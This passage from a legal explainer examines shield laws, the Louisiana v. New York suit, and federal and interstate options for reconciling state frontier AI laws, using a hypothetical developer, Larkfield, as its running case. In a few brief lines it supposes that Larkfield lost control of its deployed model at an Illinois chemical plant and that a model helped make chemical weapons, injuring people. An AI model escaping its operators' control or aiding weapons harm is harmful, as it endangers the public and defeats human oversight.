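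A state doesn't necessarily avoid the penal exception by letting private plaintiffs sue in its place. A stranger who wins $100,000 and keeps $10,000 has suffered no loss, so the award looks like punishment. A relative's claim is harder to dismiss. New York would point out that the minimum award is unrelated to the relative's actual loss. The relative would answer that the director in *Huntington* had to pay a creditor a sum that did not depend on the harm his false statement had done.

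Shield laws protect least against ordinary claims for compensation. In July 2025 a Texan sued Coeytaux in a federal court in Texas under the state's wrongful death law, alleging that Coeytaux had supplied pills that the man's girlfriend used to end her pregnancies. If a plaintiff like this won damages, California would normally have to give the judgment full faith and credit. The plaintiff might not need California's help, because a federal money judgment can be registered with a federal court in another state. A state can't use its shield law to make the clerk of that court, a federal employee, refuse the filing.

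### Louisiana v. New York

On September 30, 2026, Louisiana, Alabama and Arkansas filed suit in a federal court in Louisiana against nearly 30 abortion pill providers and a pharmacy. The same day, they asked the Supreme Court for permission to sue New York, Massachusetts and California directly there, which the Constitution allows in disputes between states. The Court can take such a case if five justices agree, as Garnet Henderson (2026) explains in *Three States Try Express Lane to Supreme Court Over ‘Shield’ Laws*.

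The three states argue that the shield laws violate full faith and credit, the equal sovereignty of the states and the dormant commerce clause, and that the laws are a public nuisance. The nuisance claim resembles Georgia's 1907 case against the Tennessee copper companies, but concerns pills rather than fumes.

Full faith and credit is the objecting states' most promising claim, though it covers only some of their objections. It could require a state to enforce another's compensation awards, but states have never had to collect each other's fines or extradite people who didn't flee the state seeking them. The commerce clause is an odd basis for a challenge, because a law that helps doctors serve patients across state lines removes a barrier to trade. Courts have so far used equal sovereignty to limit how Congress treats the states, and haven't applied it to how states treat each other.

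California, Massachusetts and New York's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed on November 30, argues that the plaintiffs can raise the same issues in other courts and can't challenge different provisions as a single unit. Louisiana's complaint anticipates this objection, contending that a shield law's power comes from "the combined effect of all its provisions," which assures residents that they can break another state's law without consequences. This fairly describes how the laws work, but it is less obvious why several lawful refusals to help should become unlawful when a legislature adopts them together.

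The law professors David Cohen, Greer Donley and Rachel Rebouché helped develop the case for shield laws in *The New Abortion Battleground* (2023). They argued that much of the law on conflicts between states is unsettled, and that a state has considerable room to keep its officials and courts from helping punish care that is lawful there. They also recognized that such laws would strain the cooperation states normally extend to one another. Katherine Florey's work on civil liability for abortion shows that this strategy has limits, because the Constitution does little to stop a state from applying its own civil law to conduct elsewhere, and other states must usually honor the resulting judgments.

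Opponents object that shield laws let one state cancel another state's policy within that other state's borders. ACLJ (2026), a conservative legal group that filed a brief supporting Louisiana, argues that this betrays the "more perfect union" the Constitution was meant to create. The objection has force even for people who support abortion rights, because other states can copy the method. For instance, Texas could protect residents who mail gun parts to New Yorkers in violation of New York law.

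By December 3 the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. It often declines suits between states. In March 2025, for example, it refused to let Alabama and other states sue California and four more states over their climate lawsuits against oil companies. The docket (*No. 22O158*) records dissents from only Justices Thomas and Alito.

If the Court ruled for Louisiana by narrowing the penal exception, Illinois could collect its AI fines in California or Texas. But Louisiana also relies on the "horizontal separation of powers," citing the same footnote in the pork case that xAI cited against Colorado. If the Court turned that footnote into a firm rule against one state interfering in another, frontier developers would use it to challenge the frontier AI laws themselves.

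### Drafting a shield law for AI

No state appears to have proposed a shield law for AI developers. Montana's right-to-compute law comes closest, but it doesn't bar state officials from helping Illinois enforce its laws.

A legislature could adapt the abortion shield laws to AI fairly easily. Texas, which hosts Larkfield's data centers, could pass an act protecting "lawful AI development" in the state. The act would define that term to include training a model in Texas wherever the model's users are, just as the abortion laws cover care by a local doctor wherever the patient is.

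| Provision of the Texas act | What it would do for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Refuse to extradite anyone who was not in the other state | Nothing for now, because the three frontier laws impose fines, not prison sentences |
| Issue no Texas subpoenas for another state's investigation | A little, although an Illinois court could still order Larkfield itself to produce its records |
| Refuse to collect other states' fines | A little, because Texas could probably refuse anyway |
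| Refuse to enforce damages awards | Nothing, because full faith and credit would override it |
| Let developers countersue | Almost nothing against an attorney general, and some leverage against private plaintiffs |
| Forbid companies to give other states information about training in Texas | Harm, because Larkfield could not obey both Texas and Illinois |

The countersuit would be especially unhelpful to Larkfield. Attorneys general enforce the frontier laws, and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that one state's courts can't hear a private suit against another state without that other state's consent. Larkfield could countersue an injured person who had sued it, but a Texas court would need personal jurisdiction over that person. If the person had already won damages in Illinois, a countersuit to take the money back would also conflict with Texas's duty to honor the Illinois judgment.

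The last provision would create the first true contradiction among state AI laws. Illinois requires Larkfield to give its auditor the material reasonably needed for the audit, some of which would concern training in Texas. An ordinary shield law avoids this problem because it mostly restrains the state's own officials. Louisiana's complaint alleges that some abortion shield laws also stop private entities from cooperating with other states, so a Texas legislator would have a model for the stricter version. Although the ban would be meant to protect Larkfield, the company would probably lobby against it because it could not comply with both states' laws.

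### A doctor can stay home, but a developer can't

The shield law protects Carpenter because almost everything another state could seize or threaten is in New York. She lives and works there, New York issued her license to practice, and she has nothing in Texas for the state to seize.

Larkfield is in a very different position. If its 800,000 users in Illinois bring in the same revenue per person as its other users, it earns about $80 million a year there. A $1 million fine is less than five days of that revenue. Illinois wouldn't need help from Texas or California to collect it, because an Illinois court could order a business in Chicago that owes Larkfield money to pay the state instead. Larkfield's bank probably has branches in Illinois too. Even if the state could find nothing to seize, few companies would give up $80 million a year to avoid paying $1 million.

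Larkfield also can't ignore the lawsuit, as Carpenter did. A default judgment against a doctor is hard to collect, but one against a company with customers, investors and business partners across the country would be expensive even before anyone enforced it. OpenAI is accordingly fighting Florida's case in court, although its headquarters are on the other side of the country.

A developer's home state usually has the most to protect, and for most of the industry that state is California. California has little reason to shield Larkfield from laws that New York and Illinois copied from its own. It might be more willing to resist Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development. California could refuse to help Florida collect contempt fines if their purpose was to punish the company, but Florida could still take the money from OpenAI's Florida revenue or restrict its business there.

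A shield would help a developer more if it resembled Carpenter. An example would be a nonprofit laboratory in Austin that trains a frontier model with donated computing power and posts the weights online for free. All its staff and money are in Texas, and it has no paying customers. Illinois would struggle to collect anything from it, and the Texas act would make that even harder. But its revenue would be too small for it to owe the fines in the three frontier laws. Its main financial risk would be a lawsuit by someone the model had helped to injure, and Texas would have to enforce any damages that person won.

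## How Congress or the states could settle the conflict

A court can hold that Illinois has gone too far, but it can't write a replacement rule. Congress can, because its power over interstate commerce easily covers companies that sell AI models nationwide. The states can also remove some of the differences without waiting for Congress.

### What Congress can do about state law

Congress can choose among several approaches, and they solve different problems.

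| What Congress does | Duplicate duties | Stricter state rules | Contradictory state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a minimum that states may exceed | Remain, with federal duties added | Remain | Remain possible |
| Sets a maximum that states may not exceed | May remain, if states can copy the federal duties | Removed | Mostly removed |
| Bars state laws on one subject | Removed on that subject | Removed on that subject | Removed on that subject |
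| Approves state laws that courts might strike down | Remain | Remain, and become safer | Remain possible |

The last approach, already used for insurance, is for Congress to permit state laws that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise bar. It can do this because judges infer the clause from Congress's silence. South Carolina taxed out-of-state insurers 3 percent of their premiums from business in the state, but did not impose that tax on its own insurers. Courts almost always strike down such discrimination. But in 1945 Congress passed a statute leaving the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states, and in *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946) the Supreme Court upheld the tax because of that statute.

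A federal statute approving state audit requirements would defeat a commerce clause challenge to Illinois's audit, though Larkfield could still raise free speech or due process claims. The Supreme Court said in 1984 that Congress's approval must be "unmistakably clear," and a clause that says only that a federal act doesn't preempt state law is usually not enough.

Congress also can't simply order states not to legislate. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the sports betting case, the Court explained that a valid preemption clause has to regulate private parties, for example by giving them a federal right to operate free of certain state duties. A statute that set federal rules for developers and barred state ones would probably meet that test, while a bare ban on state AI laws would be easier to challenge. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill, according to Future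 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much narrower proposal in June 2026. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws, their common-law remedies and their rules on what happens once a model is available.

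The sponsors expected the draft to displace all three frontier laws. A document from Trahan's office said the laws would be "federalized," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The document also listed California's training-data law, which xAI is challenging, among those the draft would preempt.

It is unclear which state rules the draft would preempt. It would probably displace California's rules on how Larkfield plans and tests a model before release. But Larkfield's model was already on the market when the company lost control of it at the Illinois chemical plant. New York and Illinois could argue that their 72-hour reporting rules still apply because they concern events after deployment. If they succeeded, Larkfield would have to file those reports as well as the federal one, which the draft requires within 15 days. It is also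 unclear whether letting a company's own engineers use a model counts as deployment, because the preemption section's definition doesn't mention outside customers.

The draft's preemption of state laws and its federal audits would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so California could then enforce SB 53 again, and Illinois could require its own audit just as the federal one ended.

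### The July bill

The sponsors revised the draft and introduced part of it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill no longer distinguishes between development and deployment (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. The bar has no expiry date, and the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

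Larkfield would take on federal duties in exchange. If it had spent $1.5 billion on AI development over the past three years, it would be a "large frontier developer" under the bill. It would then have to publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents to the Commerce Department and pay for an independent compliance audit every year, similar to the Illinois audit it would no longer face. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield hid an accident for 30 days and a court counted each day, the maximum would be $30 million, compared with $3 million for a first offense under the three state laws together.

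State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties. But under the bill's extra verification rules for the very largest developers, a Justice Department suit over the same violation would put a state's suit on hold. A lenient administration could use that power to delay a suit by California for some time.

The word "new" in the preemption clause could mean obligations that go beyond the federal act or only those that states adopt later. The sponsors clearly meant to cover existing laws, and the bar on "enforcing" state laws supports that reading, but a state could argue that its existing law survives. The clause covers what developers disclose and report, not what their employees do, so California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive. The ownership statements that New York and Illinois require might survive too.

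A larger gap is that the July bill doesn't clearly stop states from requiring developers to remove virology papers from training data, or from banning the release of a risky model. Such rules aren't disclosure, audit or reporting duties. One of the bill's exceptions does suggest that its sponsors assumed states would not regulate training. The June draft covered training rules directly, so it addressed the more serious potential conflict, while the July bill mainly addresses laws that companies can already follow at the same time.

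Florida's request for a court order requiring third-party approval of OpenAI's guardrails would raise another difficulty. Florida relies on consumer protection law, and the July bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. But the order itself would target an AI developer and might impose a form of outside audit. OpenAI would argue that the bill preempts the order even though it doesn't preempt the law behind it.

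### What would happen to an injury claim

The June draft would not affect the Illinois victim's negligence claim against Larkfield, because it expressly preserves common-law remedies. The July bill has no such sentence and bars any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the three areas. In 2008, the Supreme Court read the word "requirement" in a medical-device statute to include duties that courts impose through negligence suits.

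The victim's basic claim should still survive, since negligence law applies to everyone and the bill preserves generally applicable requirements. Larkfield would have a better defense if the victim argued that the company was negligent in not hiring a second auditor or publishing more test results. A claim that Larkfield released a model it knew would help make chemical weapons is much further from the three areas. If the bill displaced SB 53, the victim could no longer argue that skipping a promised test violated that law, but could instead cite the federal duty to follow the framework.

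Under both texts, a federally licensed verifier would be immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except those for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The June draft would require Larkfield to hire such a verifier, so the victim could sue Larkfield but would have little chance against the verifier that had approved its safeguards.

### The Senate draft and the House outline

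Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another approach in September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so the extent is unknown. A federal duty of care could help the Illinois victim by setting a standard for Larkfield's conduct, or hurt the victim by replacing state negligence law.

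The SAFE AI Act, a House outline of November 19, would leave stricter state laws in place. According to a release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, it would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The Act's Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

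| Proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Mostly displaced for three years, incident reports uncertain | Same, with the ownership statement also uncertain | Survives |
| July bill | Framework and reporting duties displaced, whistleblower rules probably survive | Framework and reporting duties displaced, ownership statement may survive | Should survive, except perhaps where it demands more audits or disclosure |
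| Senate draft | Reportedly displaced | Reportedly displaced | Unknown without a text |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |

The SAFE AI Act would at first give Larkfield a fourth set of duties. But all three states can accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of some of their own duties. The bill might meet Illinois's condition of equivalent audits, since Maloy said it "brings in an outside set of eyes." A federal minimum could remove much of the duplication without preempting state law, if the state agencies used those powers.

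### One national rule or several

Supporters of preemption say developers need to know what the law is wherever they operate. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The June draft describes model development as important to the national economy and international competitiveness. A national regulator would also be better placed than fifty state offices to use classified information about biological weapons. When a model is the same everywhere, people in Ohio can fairly object to California's legislature deciding how it works, because they can't vote there.

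Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. He told Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's minimum into a federal maximum, and he argues that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress has stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups suing developers in San Francisco, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it gave too little protection to justify displacing state safeguards.

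The July bill met some of these objections. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed it after opposing the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson still objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the licensing rules. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

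The three existing state laws are so similar that the case for uniformity is weaker than its supporters suggest. It would be much stronger if states began to regulate training. A federal law that barred only conflicting state rules on training would address that problem and leave states free to require reports and audits, but none of the proposals takes that form.

### Prospects after the elections

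None of these proposals has become law. The House sent the July bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Senate draft and the House outline were not yet bills when they became public.

The Democrats' victory in November improves the chances of a federal minimum, but the party, which includes Trahan, Peters and Jacobs, doesn't agree on preemption. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. A likely bargain would trade stronger federal rules for some preemption. Similar bargains on data privacy have repeatedly failed, but agreement may be easier on frontier AI because it involves far fewer companies.

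### What the president can do without Congress

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties are supreme over state law. An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can override state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president the power to do so. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas, even though he was trying to carry out a treaty obligation. Trump's order of December 11, 2025, has even less legal support, because it concerns AI, a field in which Congress has passed no general statute.

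The order therefore works through agencies. The Justice Department set up its task force and joined xAI's case against Colorado, which is now stalled. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify onerous state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Listing a law can lead to a lawsuit or put the state's funding at risk, but the state can keep enforcing it.

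The order also told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law preempts state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers. If the commission's 2026 proposal keeps to that subject, it has little bearing on the frontier laws, which regulate documents and reports, not answers. A policy statement also wouldn't bind a court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its drug-labeling rules preempted state injury claims, and upheld a patient's award. The commission could try to write a binding regulation, but it would need authority from Congress and have to show a real conflict with state law.

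Withholding federal money may be more effective. The order directs Commerce to deny states with onerous AI laws some of the leftover money from a $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allows. It also directs other agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. But Congress controls federal spending, and agencies can add only the conditions it has authorized. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department attached immigration conditions to police grants. Several federal appeals courts rejected them, though the court covering New York allowed them. Even if the threat was unlawful, a state could give in before any court ruled. If Illinois expected to lose $100 million in grants, for example, its legislature might suspend the audit.

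### Whether Washington can sue under the commerce clause

The federal government can probably bring such a suit. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction the government had obtained against a railroad strike, reasoning that the government could ask a court to remove obstructions to interstate commerce. In May 2025 the Justice Department sued New York and Vermont, partly on commerce clause grounds, over laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage.

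New York could object that *Debs* concerned a physical blockade, and that the dormant commerce clause protects Congress's power, not the president's policy. Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times and has not done so. These objections might persuade some judges to dismiss the suit, but the federal government's general interest in enforcing the Constitution is a strong answer.

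The Justice Department can sue a state directly in federal court, which gives it an advantage over a company such as Larkfield, which normally has to sue state officials. The department would still face the same legal test, because the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* applies whoever the plaintiff is.

### What states can do without Congress

New York and Illinois have already done the most useful thing states can do alone, which is to copy California's law. But matching laws can diverge over time, and Larkfield must still file the same facts in three states. A state could remove that duplication by recognizing another state's filings. If California and Illinois accepted the report that New York requires within 72 hours, Larkfield could report the chemical plant accident once, and New York would only have to share the report with the other two states.

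The saving on audits would be much larger. If all fifty states required an audit but accepted each other's, Larkfield could pay for one $2 million audit instead of fifty. Each state would have to insist on equivalent standards, or developers would choose the state with the most lenient auditors.

States can also enforce their laws together. Attorneys general already work together on large consumer cases, and in 2025 officials from seven states, including California, formed a group to coordinate privacy investigations. A joint investigation of Larkfield would spare it three separate sets of document requests and could end in one settlement, but it wouldn't change what each law requires.

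States could go further by forming an interstate compact, a formal agreement that each member state enacts as law. Life insurance already has one. Insurers used to seek approval for a new policy from each state separately. Under the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, they can file it once with a joint commission, which checks it against common standards. Approval lets the insurer sell the policy in all of the more than 40 member states, though a state can opt out of a particular standard. An AI compact could work the same way, with one office receiving safety frameworks and incident reports and setting the qualifications for auditors.

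The insurance compact also has weaknesses that would matter for AI. California and New York have long stayed out of it, and an AI compact would achieve little without them. The insurance compact's standards can also conflict with a member state's statutes. Colorado law let life insurers refuse to pay after a suicide only in a policy's first year, but the standard set by the compact's commission allowed two years. In 2020 Colorado's supreme court held that the commission could not override the statute, noting that Congress had never approved the compact.

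The Constitution requires Congress's consent for compacts between states, but the Supreme Court has read this to cover only agreements that would increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. California, New York and Illinois could probably agree on shared filings without consent. Consent would still be valuable because it can turn a compact into federal law, which would override a member state's conflicting statute. Even with consent, the compact would not bind Texas unless Texas chose to join.
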